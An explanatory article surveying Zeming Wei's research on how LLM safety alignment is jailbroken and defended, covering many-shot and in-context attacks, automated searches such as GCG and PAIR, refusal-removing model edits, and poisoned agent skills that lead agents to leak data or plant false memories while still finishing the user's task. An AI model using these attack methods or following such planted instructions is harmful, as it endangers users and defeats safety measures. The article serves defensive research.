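# Zeming Wei's Research on How the Safety Alignment of Language Models Breaks and Can Be Strengthened

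## From robust image classifiers to language model safety

Zeming Wei (魏泽明) is a machine learning researcher from Peking University who studies the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and Wei's work on that training repeatedly finds that the same means can weaken or strengthen a model's refusal. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that a few example conversations at the start of the input can do either, and named the two methods the in-context attack and the in-context defense. Attackers also run automated searches for text that defeats refusal, and *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) describes a search for a short prefix that protects it. In *Adversarial Representation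 Engineering*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024) used one model-editing procedure both to reinforce refusal and to remove it.

Wei came to language model safety from image classification, where researchers had for years treated attack and defence as two halves of a single optimization problem. That background helps explain much of his approach.

### Wei and his co-authors

He did the work above as an undergraduate. According to Wei's homepage, he entered Peking University's College of Engineering in 2020, moved to the School of Mathematical Sciences in 2021 and was due to graduate in June 2025. He was a visiting student at the University of California, Berkeley, from August to December 2023. His list of advisers and senior co-authors includes David Wagner of Berkeley, who with Nicholas Carlini had bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017. Wei has probably stayed at Peking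 University as a doctoral student, since his homepage lists two of its elite PhD programmes, in mathematics and in applied mathematics, though the page's news ends in June 2025. The ACL Anthology's author page, *Zeming Wei*, lists four papers from 2026, including a benchmark for attacks hidden in the reusable skills that AI agents load.

The language model papers came from two groups at Peking University. One is Yisen Wang's group, in the School of Intelligence Science and Technology. Wei was first author of the paper on example conversations, and Yisen Wang was its corresponding author. Yichuan Mo led the work on protective prefixes, with Yuji Wang, Wei and Yisen Wang, according to the bibliography dblp. Taiye Chen and Wei contributed equally to a later defence, safety context retrieval, which looks up refusal examples similar to the incoming request.

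The other group formed around Meng Sun, a professor whose fields include formal verification of software and the safety of large models, according to Peking University (2025). The representation-editing paper came from this group. Yihao Zhang was first author, Wei was second, and Jun Sun of Singapore Management University and Meng Sun were the corresponding authors.

### Refusal, jailbreaks and how to count them

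Safety alignment is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests while staying helpful on others. A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to answer the kind of request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks exploit in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). For example, a model given five film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", will label a sixth. Each such example is called a demonstration. In safety work, a demonstration pairs a request with a response that either complies or refuses.

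The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers under a given attack, so a lower rate is safer. The refusal rate is 100% minus that figure. The quick way to compute either is to search each response for phrases such as "I cannot" and count every response without one as a successful attack. This method can miss responses that apologize and then comply, and it can count rambling that contains none of the phrases as a success. Wei and colleagues therefore ran a second check with a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge harmfulness, and a person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed.

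Even a careful count depends on the test set. With no attack at all, the open model Vicuna-7b answered 1% of the requests in AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful requests, and 19% of those in HarmBench, a newer collection that also covers copyright violations. For GPT-4 the figures were 0% and 11%. The scoring differed too, since the HarmBench runs relied on the judge model alone. An attack success rate from one paper is hardly ever comparable with a rate from another unless both used the same requests and the same judge. (These are also 2023 models, several generations behind current ones.)

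Four automated attacks recur as tests in this literature:

- GCG is a search, guided by the model's own gradients, for a string of text that defeats refusal.
- AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts over many generations.
- PAIR is a loop in which a second language model revises the prompt in light of the target's responses.
- TAP widens that loop into a tree of attempts.

Wei's experiments use GCG and AutoDAN as white-box attacks, which require access to the model's internals, and PAIR and TAP as black-box attacks, which need only its responses.

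### Adversarial training on images

An attacker can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that no person would notice, and a classifier will call it a dog. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017, is training on the worst such alterations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \;\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

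Here $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label, both drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The classifier's weights are $\theta$, the alteration to the image is $\delta$, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the classifier's output is. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the alteration.

CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. A common bound lets every value change by at most 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The inner maximization shifts all 3,072 values slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, moves any that fall outside the bound back inside it, and repeats. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights so that the classifier still outputs "cat" for an altered picture of a cat. With ten rounds of shifting, training takes about ten times as much computation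 as usual.

Wei's image papers deal with the other drawbacks of adversarial training. One is that it protects some classes much better than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that on CIFAR-10 it raised errors on ordinary pictures of dogs and cats far more than on pictures of cars and ships, and also gave the animals less protection against attack. In *CFA* (2023), which appeared at the vision conference CVPR, Wei, Yifei Wang, Yiwen Guo and Yisen Wang proposed adjusting the strength of the training attack for each class. Others have since optimized directly for the worst class. *GF-Score* (2026) points out that all these methods change how a model is trained, so they don't help an auditor assess a finished one. The same problem arises with language models, where a low average attack success rate over 500 harmful requests can hide one kind of request that gets through nearly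 every time.

The more common complaint about adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, reported a method that partly avoids this loss, and Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) developed the result further in an ICML paper, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. Sharpness-aware minimization perturbs the network's weights during training instead of the images. The duality is easiest to see in one linear layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Altering the input gives $W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta$, and altering the weights gives $(W+\delta)x = Wx + \delta x$. Both methods therefore train later layers on a perturbed version of $Wx$.

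A toy model in the same paper shows where the accuracy goes. Each input has one sturdy feature, which matches the correct label with probability $p$, and $n$ faint features, each leaning towards the correct label by a small amount $\eta$. Ordinary training gives the sturdy feature a weight, relative to all the faint ones together, of

$$W_R = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}.$$

Adversarial training replaces $\eta$ with $\eta-\epsilon$, so the relative weight doubles if the attacker can shift each feature by half of $\eta$. Because the faint features are informative, a classifier that relies on them less will make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. Sharpness-aware minimization also increases the relative weight, but by a much smaller factor of roughly $1+\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is now the size of the weight perturbation.

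The experiments fit that picture. These are results on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, under a strong battery of attacks called AutoAttack with a small bound:

| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Adam optimizer) | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Ordinary (SGD optimizer) | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 78.7% | 25.4% |
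| Adversarial training, mildest setting | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training, common setting | 58.3% | 52.4% |

Zhang and colleagues lead with the rise from 3.4% to 25.4%, but that comparison uses the weaker of the two ordinary optimizers. The gain over SGD is 14 points. They also suggest the method as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when accuracy comes first. The case for this is narrower than it sounds, because in their results the mildest adversarial training was more than twice as robust as the sharpness-aware model, while losing about two points of accuracy relative to SGD. The sharpness-aware method still has the advantages that it needs less computation and loses no accuracy.

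Adversarial training can also go on too long. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and found it most robust after the 108th. After that, it kept improving on attacked training images but got worse on attacked test images, a pattern known as robust overfitting. They attribute this to the network losing features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps the network rule out "cat", but it also raises the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car, which increases the training loss because the label is 100% "car". In their account, the network stops using these shared features once it has run out of easier ways to reduce the loss.

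To test this, they measured how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score, then how much those contributions overlapped between classes. The overlap grew until the most robust checkpoint, then shrank markedly by the end of training. When a teacher network supplied softer labels that assign some probability to similar classes, the overlap persisted and the model kept most of its robustness. This correlation across checkpoints, supported by a simplified mathematical model, makes the explanation plausible but doesn't rule out other causes.

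### From pixels to sentences

Some habits from research on image classifiers apply directly to language models. One is specifying what the attacker can see and how much the attacker can change, because a robustness figure means little without that information. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, turns such threat models, along with assumptions about the attacker's costs, into machine-readable profiles for repeatable tests. Another habit is searching for the worst case, since a model that withstands known jailbreaks may fail against a new one.

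Wei's work on language models also uses adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. When Wei and colleagues ran GCG with their protective demonstrations already in the prompt, the defence held up much less well than against attack text prepared on other models, so the easier test alone would have greatly overstated the method's strength.

The trade-off between robustness and usefulness also appears in language models, which start refusing harmless requests, whereas a classifier misreads a few more pictures. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these refusals as a frequent result of adversarial training.

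The formula is harder to apply to text. A colour value can go from 120 to 121, but a word like "kettle" has no equally small change, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient in small steps and has to search among discrete substitutions. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and tested it against two word-substitution attacks, PSO and IGA. They found that protection against one attack did not reliably extend to the other. Adding IGA's examples to the training data cut that attack's success from 84.1% to 71.7% but left PSO's almost unchanged, at 22.1% compared with 22.7% before. Adding PSO's examples cut PSO's success to 16.9%, while IGA's rose to 86.8%. This was a weak form of adversarial training, because it added examples from known attacks to the data and did not search for new ones at every step.

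Language models also have no equivalent of $\epsilon$, the bound on how much an attacker can change the input. The bound makes sense for pictures because a cat with every colour value shifted by at most 8 is still plainly a cat. Someone attacking a chatbot has no reason to keep the changes small. They can rewrite the request completely or put twenty invented conversations in front of it, and a defence that is sound within some fixed distance of the original wording gives little assurance against either. A picture also comes with a correct label, whereas whether a response does harm depends on what it means, so scoring needs judge models and people.

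In 2023 Wei and colleagues called adversarial training of language models "somewhat impractical and ineffective", given the number of parameters and the amount of data. That judgment is now dated, because later researchers, such as Yi and colleagues, apply the adversarial step to a model's internal activations, which are continuous, so small steps become possible again. Wei's collaborators looked for ways to set attack against defence with less computation. Prompt adversarial tuning uses a short protective prefix, and adversarial representation engineering uses a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The in-context methods need no training.

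## Example conversations that weaken or strengthen refusal

To use the in-context defense, a developer picks a few harmful requests, writes a refusal for each, and puts these pairs before every user's request, as if they were earlier turns of the conversation. The developer can use the same pairs for every user and does not need access to the model's weights. The in-context attack uses the same layout but replaces the refusals with compliant answers, so anyone who can send the model a long message can attempt it.

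Wei and colleagues tested both methods on AdvBench with the models of 2023. On Vicuna-7b, the attack success rate rose from 1% with no demonstrations to 87% with ten. On GPT-4 it rose from 0% to 81% with twenty. Two refusal demonstrations gave Vicuna this much protection:

| Attack on Vicuna | Success, no defence | Success, two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GCG text prepared on other models | 60% | 4% |
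| Ten harmful demonstrations | 87% | 56% |
| GCG run against the defended input | 95% | 75% |

In 2026, Wei, Wang and Li published a journal version with Yichuan Mo and Yisen Wang in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. In it, they present the two methods as tools for testing models and for protecting deployed ones.

### Why a few examples are enough

Wei and colleagues explain these results by treating the model as a mixture of two distributions over text. One, $P_H$, answers harmful requests and has weight $\lambda$. The other, $P_S$, refuses them and has weight $1-\lambda$:

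$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S$$

In a well-aligned model $\lambda$ is small. Each demonstration is evidence about which distribution the conversation comes from. Suppose that a compliant answer is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $P_H$ as under $P_S$. By Bayes' rule, $k$ such demonstrations change the weight from $\lambda$ to $\lambda_k$, where

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{1-\lambda_k} \;\ge\; e^{k\Delta}\,\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-\lambda_k \;\le\; \frac{e^{-k\Delta}}{\lambda}.$$

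Let $R_H$ and $R_S$ be the probabilities that the two distributions answer the attacker's real request. The model's own probability is $\lambda_k R_H + (1-\lambda_k)R_S$, which falls short of $R_H$ by at most $1-\lambda_k$. Doubling that bound for slack and requiring it to be no larger than $\epsilon$ gives the number of harmful demonstrations that is sure to be enough:

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)$$

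This example uses $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 1$, so that each demonstration multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A model with $\lambda = 0.01$ starts at odds of 1 to 99. Five harmful demonstrations bring the odds to about 3 to 2. The formula gives nine demonstrations, which bring the odds to about 82 to 1. If further alignment training makes harmful behaviour a hundred times rarer, cutting $\lambda$ to 0.0001, the formula gives 13, so the attacker needs only four more demonstrations.

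For refusal demonstrations, $1-\lambda$ replaces $\lambda$, and the formula gives four when $\lambda = 0.01$. These four refusals are unnecessary when the input contains no attack, because this model is already within 0.01 of the safe distribution. When the attacker's examples are also in the input, a developer needs roughly one refusal to cancel each harmful example, so the result of four doesn't mean that defending takes half as much effort as attacking.

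The Vicuna results fit that reading fairly well. If the attack success rate stands in for $\lambda_k$, ten harmful examples raised the log-odds by about 6.5, or 0.65 each. The two refusals lowered them by about 1.7, or 0.8 each. At that rate, undoing ten harmful examples would take about eight refusals. This is a rough estimate from three data points, but it suggests that the defence fell short mainly because the attacker had more examples.

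### Where the assumptions are weak

The derivation assumes that the context changes only the mixture weight, so $R_H$ and $R_S$ stay the same whatever comes before the request. This is a strong assumption, because ten examples also convey a topic, a format and a length, any of which could change either distribution.

The theorem also assumes that the final request is openly harmful, but real attackers often disguise it. The disguise may act as further evidence for $P_H$, like a few extra harmful demonstrations, in which case more refusals will cancel it. Or it may hide the request so well that even $P_S$ answers, which makes $R_S$ high. Adding refusals then won't help, because they push the model towards a distribution that also complies.

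Some results in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* look like the two cases. Under the in-context defense, GPT-3.5's attack success rate fell from 28% to 5% for prompts that forbid the usual wording of a refusal. For requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, it fell only from 32% to 27%. On GPT-4, the defense reduced the Base64 rate from 13% to 5%, so the problem may depend on the model. GCG's 75% success rate against the defended input probably belongs here too, since GCG searches for any text that gets a response despite the refusals.

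### Two conflicts over the numbers

Wei and colleagues reported a 58% success rate for the in-context attack on Llama-2, Meta's 2023 open model. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, which shares three authors with the journal version, reports a 0% success rate for the attack on undefended Llama-2-7B.

The most likely explanation is the number of demonstrations. The 0% came from five demonstrations, which also gave 56% on Vicuna and 10% on GPT-4, well below the 87% and 81% that Wei and colleagues got with ten and twenty. If the 58% also came from more than five demonstrations, the mixture model would predict a jump this large. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the harmful weight rises from 1.5% after five demonstrations to 69% after ten. Scoring may explain a little of the gap. The paper with the lower figure counted a response as safe if it contained any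 phrase from a list that includes "Hello" and "It seems", so it could have missed some successful attacks. The choice of examples and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of the input) could also matter.

The two papers' results also conflict on usefulness. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers in short conversations out of 10, Wei and colleagues found that the in-context defense raised GPT-4's score from 8.89 to 9.24. In the later paper, GPT-4's score fell from 9.32 to 6.67 and GPT-3.5's from 8.39 to 5.61. Vicuna's score barely changed, from 6.55 to 6.43.

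The undefended GPT-4 scores in the two papers differ by 0.43, which is more than the 0.35 that Wei and colleagues' defence seemed to add, so that gain is probably noise. The drop of 2.65 is too large to dismiss as noise, and GPT-4 also lost about eight points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports a third measurement that is much closer to the original result. After they inserted ten refusals, GPT-4o's score fell from 9.2 to 9.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 9.0 to 8.8.

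The large drop may therefore come from how the safety text entered the GPT models' input in that one set of tests. A short reminder to be safe, with no demonstrations, lowered GPT-4's score even more in those tests, to 6.28. This explanation is a guess, because the paper's appendix lists the one demonstration used for each of Vicuna and Llama-2 but none for the GPT models. Most of the evidence points to a small drop.

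### One refusal after a long run of harmful examples

Models now accept much longer inputs than in 2023, so an attacker can supply dozens or hundreds of harmful demonstrations, a method called many-shot jailbreaking. Chen and colleagues tested it on HarmBench, mostly with 32 demonstrations. It succeeded 63.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B but only 10.2% on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower rates are hard to explain with the mixture model. If each of 32 examples multiplied the odds by 2.7, GPT-4o would have needed a starting $\lambda$ of about $10^{-15}$ for the attack to succeed so rarely. Each example probably has a much smaller effect on models like GPT-4o.

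The in-context defense did little here. With ten refusals in the prompt, the attack success rate fell from 63.5% to 55.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.2% to 9.7% on GPT-4o. By the same calculation as before, each refusal lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.04 on Llama, compared with 0.8 on Vicuna.

Position seems to explain much of this weakness. Chen and colleagues took a single refusal demonstration and moved it around the input to Llama-3.1-8B:

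| Place of the refusal demonstration | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the user's final request | 4.2% |

The order of demonstrations evidently makes a large difference, since one well-placed refusal did far more than ten in the usual position. The mixture model doesn't account for this, because in it a demonstration multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever it appears. Chen and colleagues call the last arrangement SafeEnd. On all four of their main models, it also reduced the success rate to 0.0% for two attacks that lead up to a harmful request over several turns.

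The model apparently doesn't refuse everything, even though the text nearest its response is then a refusal of some other request. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 9.0% to 9.2%.

Their explanation starts from the model's representation of a request, the vector of internal activations that it computes at a given layer. They took one harmful request, put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before it, and plotted the representation at the last token. It moved step by step from the region of harmful prompts to that of harmless ones. They interpret the movement as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which reading $N$ examples shifts the representation $Z$ of a request $x$ roughly as one step of training on them would:

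$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. A refusal is supposed to add a shift in the opposite direction.

The measured drift is good evidence that harmful examples change how the model processes the request. The derivation is weaker because it assumes, rather than shows, that context acts like a training step. It also averages over the examples, and as written doesn't explain why sixteen should move the representation further than two. Applying it to SafeEnd raises another problem, because each token's representation in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. A refusal placed after the request therefore can't change the request's representation, only what the model computes afterwards.

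The results also need some caution because the paper gives two figures for Qwen2.5-7B at 32 harmful demonstrations. The main comparison reports 39.5%, while the test of longer inputs reports 22.0% and reaches 39.5% only at 256 demonstrations. More importantly, Chen and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work. Attack success is near zero when attackers don't expect the final refusal, but the in-context defense had roughly the same result before Wei and colleagues ran GCG against it.

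### Demonstrations alongside a system prompt

Most deployed chatbots already have a system prompt, so a developer wants to know what refusal demonstrations add to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compared two kinds. A role prompt tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant. A task prompt tells it that its task is to give safe responses. They added three demonstrations to each and applied six hand-written jailbreaks to the AdvBench requests. The figures are the percentages of responses that a judge model rated safe:

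| Model | Role prompt | Role + three refusals | Task prompt | Task + three refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 90.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 61.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help role prompts by 2.2 points on average and hurt task prompts by 8.7, but only the second average includes the reasoning model. Over all five models, the demonstrations lowered the role-prompt results by 0.9 points. The average change over their four test sets is also −0.9 points for role prompts, with a standard deviation of 5.4, compared with −4.0 for task prompts. The harm to task prompts therefore appears real but uneven, while the benefit to role prompts depends on which models are included.

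Wang and colleagues hypothesize that demonstrations draw attention away from a task instruction but reinforce a role. But both prompts are two sentences long, come at the start, and tell the model to refuse harmful requests, so extra text should dilute them about equally. They tested only one wording of each prompt, so the difference could even come from the phrasing.

Their results count against the mixture theory. Under that theory, refusals should only ever raise the odds of the safe distribution, but they made the reasoning model 13 to 16 points less safe. Harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, should have had no effect because they are about equally likely under either distribution. With the task prompt, three such exchanges lowered Qwen-7B from 96.5% safe to 75.3%. Context evidently does more than shift the weight between two fixed distributions. Developers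 who add refusal demonstrations need to test them with the actual model and system prompt. The prompt may be enough, since the role prompt alone raised Qwen3-8B from 75.6% safe to 98.8%.

### When the user's request is harmless

So far the user has been the attacker, and the model has had a harmful request to recognize. An AI agent, which does tasks by reading files and running commands, also reads a lot of text that its user didn't write. Some of it comes from skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, code and other resources for a type of task. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2026), on which Wei is one of three equal contributors, tests what happens when someone has tampered with that material.

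The benchmark has 155 cases built on 47 ordinary tasks. In each case, the user makes a legitimate request, but the skill, often together with supporting files, steers the agent towards an unsafe act such as leaking data or storing a false record in its memory. A script written for that case then checks the files and logs for evidence of the act. An attack counts as successful if the agent carried out the act, which is a more reliable measure than searching a response for apologies.

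The attacks succeeded between 15.5% of the time, against Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and 50.3%, against Codex running GLM-5.1. The software around the model also mattered for GLM-5.1, whose rate fell to 33.5% in Claude Code, but MiniMax-M2.7 was about equally vulnerable in both. Misleading context, such as doctored examples and reference material, worked 58.7% of the time on average, while tampering with the programs that the agent runs worked 19.2% of the time. Agents often completed the user's task as well as carrying out the attack. Codex with GPT-5.5 did both in 23 of the 66 tasks it fully completed, so a user who checked only the result might notice nothing.

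Jin and colleagues then removed the supporting files from 60 cases but kept the skill's text. Successful attacks by Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from an average of 26 to 15. Nearly all the drop came from cases that depended on running code or stored state, where successes fell from about 11 to 1. In the other cases, the written instructions were mostly enough on their own, much as example conversations are in a chat.

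They also tried two defences on the same 60 cases. One gave Codex a trusted safety skill, which lists Wei as its author, and instructions about which material to trust. Successful attacks fell from 25 to 18, a larger change than the variation across three undefended runs (25 to 29), but fully completed tasks also fell, from 20 to 15. The other defence gave Claude Code, running GLM-5.1, a set of rules and scanners that block risky commands. Successful attacks rose from 19 to 20. The rules blocked eight commands across six cases, but the attack still succeeded in four of those cases.

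## Defences added to the prompt and how they fare against informed attackers

Refusal demonstrations depend on someone choosing good ones, and the same set can help one model and hurt another. In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, Yichuan Mo, Wei and colleagues used an automated search to generate the protective text instead. The developer puts the resulting prefix, which is 15 tokens (words or fragments of words) long, before every request.

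### Training a prefix against a simulated attacker

The search needs 25 harmful requests from AdvBench, each with two scripted responses: an opening that complies and a refusal. It also uses 100 ordinary questions that people had typed into the search engine Bing, with their answers. A simulated attacker adds a string of 20 tokens to the harmful requests. Each round then has two steps:

1. The search changes the attack string to make the compliant openings more likely, with the current prefix in place.
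2. It changes the prefix to make the refusals more likely despite the current attack string, while keeping the right answers to ordinary questions likely.

After 100 rounds the developer discards the attack string and keeps the prefix. If $a$ is the attack string, $d$ the prefix, $h$ a harmful request and $b$ an ordinary question, the two steps are

$$a^\star = \arg\min_{a}\; L(\text{comply} \mid d, h, a)$$

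$$d^\star = \arg\min_{d}\; \big[\alpha\, L(\text{answer} \mid d, b) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\text{refuse} \mid d, h, a)\big]$$

where the loss $L$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that response.

In adversarial training on images, the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower. In Mo and colleagues' method, each side lowers its own loss, so the attacker's loss can fall without the defender's rising. Suppose an attack string raises the probability of the compliant opening from 1% to 10% while the scripted refusal stays at 30%. The attacker's loss falls from 4.6 to 2.3, but the refusal loss stays at 1.2. The search may therefore miss the string that would weaken refusals most. Mo and colleagues call the method "min-min" in one place and "min-max" in another, but only "min-min" fits the equations. Their simulated attacker is also fairly weak,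 because one string has to work for all 25 requests, whereas image training looks for the worst alteration of each picture.

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours preserving normal answers for ordinary users over producing refusals. A prefix that makes the model refuse everything would score well if $\alpha$ were near 0, while values near 1 give refusals little weight. On Vicuna-7B, smaller values lowered both attack success and MMLU scores, much like the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classifiers.

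### When the attacker knows the prefix

These are the attack success rates on Vicuna-7B:

| Attack | No defence | Prefix hidden | Prefix known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |

With the in-context attack included, the average attack success rate fell from 70.8% to 1.8% when the prefix was hidden. General performance changed little, with the MT-Bench score rising from 6.55 to 6.68 and the MMLU score falling from 51.2 to 50.9. A prefix trained on two Vicuna models also worked on GPT-4, where it cut PAIR's success rate from 34% to 2% and lowered the MT-Bench score from 9.32 to 8.77. On GPT-3.5, it cut the success rate of Base64 requests, which refusal demonstrations had barely affected, from 32% to 2%. Mo and colleagues conjecture that the prefix carries over to other encodings and languages because it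 is gibberish rather than plain English.

For the four attacks in the table, the average is about 2% with the prefix hidden and 25% with it known. The first figure estimates how well the model resists attack text written without the defence in mind, and the second how well it resists an attacker targeting this particular system.

Mo and colleagues argue that robustness to a fully informed attacker is an ideal and not a practical goal, because developers can watch inputs and outputs, add text that users never see and keep it secret. This is reasonable for a company that serves a closed model, but less so for open models like Vicuna, since anyone who runs the weights can leave the prefix out. Secrecy is also fragile because the same prefix accompanies every request, so one leak exposes it everywhere. PAIR and TAP are black-box attacks, so a user could run them against the defended chatbot without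 seeing the prefix. Their rates of 21% and 18% may therefore be closer to what a deployed prefix would face than 1% and 2%.

### Asking the model to check its answer

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a defence that, unlike a fixed prefix, takes account of what the model is about to say. Their paper, *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, is another NeurIPS paper that Wei co-authored. In this defence, the model drafts an answer that the user doesn't see, and the system asks the model whether the draft is harmful. The model then answers again with the draft and the judgement in its context. The researchers call this in-context alignment because the context has the same form as alignment training data: a request, a response and a score.

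Their theory replaces language with a regression problem. A request is a vector $x$ of length 1, a response is a vector $y$, and the model's current prediction is $Wx$ for some matrix $W$. The model sees attempts and their scores but never the ideal response. With two attempts, of which $y_1$ has the higher score, the ranking loss is

$$L(W) = -\ln \beta_1, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{e^{-\|Wx-y_j\|^2}}{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2}+e^{-\|Wx-y_2\|^2}}.$$

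One gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the prediction by $2\eta\,(y_1 - \beta_1 y_1 - \beta_2 y_2)$, towards the better attempt and away from the weighted average of both. If the prediction is 0, the attempts are 1 and −1, and their weighted average is 0, a step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves the prediction to 0.2. If the judge had scored the attempts the wrong way round, the same step would move it to −0.2, so whether another try helps or harms depends on the quality of the judgement.

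Yifei Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can perform this step while reading its input. With suitable weights, one attention head picks out the attempt with the highest score, and a second head in the same layer computes the weighted average. For $N$ attempts, $N-1$ stacked blocks are enough. The theorems don't show that training produces such weights. The nearest evidence comes from a small 20-layer model they trained on random regression tasks with five-dimensional vectors. It became about as accurate as explicit gradient descent, while versions with a single head or without softmax attention did much worse. This result is encouraging for models trained on exactly this task, but it is weak evidence about Vicuna.

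The theory also fits the jailbreak defence only loosely. The ranking loss requires a better attempt to move towards, but after one round of checking the context contains only one attempt, which may be harmful. If it is, the refusal must come from what the model learned in alignment training, which the theory leaves out.

In practice, three rounds of checking cut the success rate of GCG attacks on Vicuna-7B from 95% to 2%, measured on 100 AdvBench requests with attack text prepared separately for each. The same version barely affected AutoDAN, whose success rate fell from 91% to 88%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to AutoDAN prompts that contain instructions to ignore earlier ones, because the system repeats the prompt in full after the check. When the system instead prompted the model to refine its earlier answer, AutoDAN's success rate fell to 29%.

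Three rounds took 7.7 times as long as a normal response. A faster version stores three earlier exchanges with their checks and puts them before each new request. It took 1.3 times as long as a normal response and also reached 2% on GCG. However, all three stored answers in the example that Wang and colleagues print are refusals, so this version closely resembles the in-context defense, which scored 4% in the same test.

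The models recognized harmful drafts nearly every time, which helps explain the GCG result. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Wang and colleagues replaced correct judgements with wrong ones, and accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of wrong ones grew. Up to three rounds were worthwhile when the judgements were correct, but results got worse after about one round when the model relied on its own judgements. An attacker would presumably target the judgement as well as the answer, but the jailbreak tests did not include such an attack.

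### Looking up refusals for each request

Fixed demonstrations are also less effective against jailbreaks that look nothing like them. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Taiye Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) keep a pool of 50,000 harmful requests with refusals. For each incoming request, a retrieval model turns the request into a vector, finds the four most similar requests in the pool and adds them, with their refusals, to the input.

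When a new jailbreak appears, the developer applies it to some harmful requests, has a well-behaved model write refusals, and adds the prompt-refusal pairs to the pool. This requires no retraining, and several models can share one pool. The lookup works with few examples. With 8 to 16 examples of Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that Microsoft described in 2024, the retrieval model found examples of the right kind nearly every time, even among 50,000 others.

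The table gives average attack success across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each of the last three attacks, the pool included 100 examples of that attack.

| Attack | No defence | Fixed refusals | Retrieved refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG text prepared on other models | 34.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| In-context attack, 50 demonstrations | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |
| PAIR | 33.3% | 21.5% | 15.9% |
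| TAP | 29.8% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| Translation into Marathi | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
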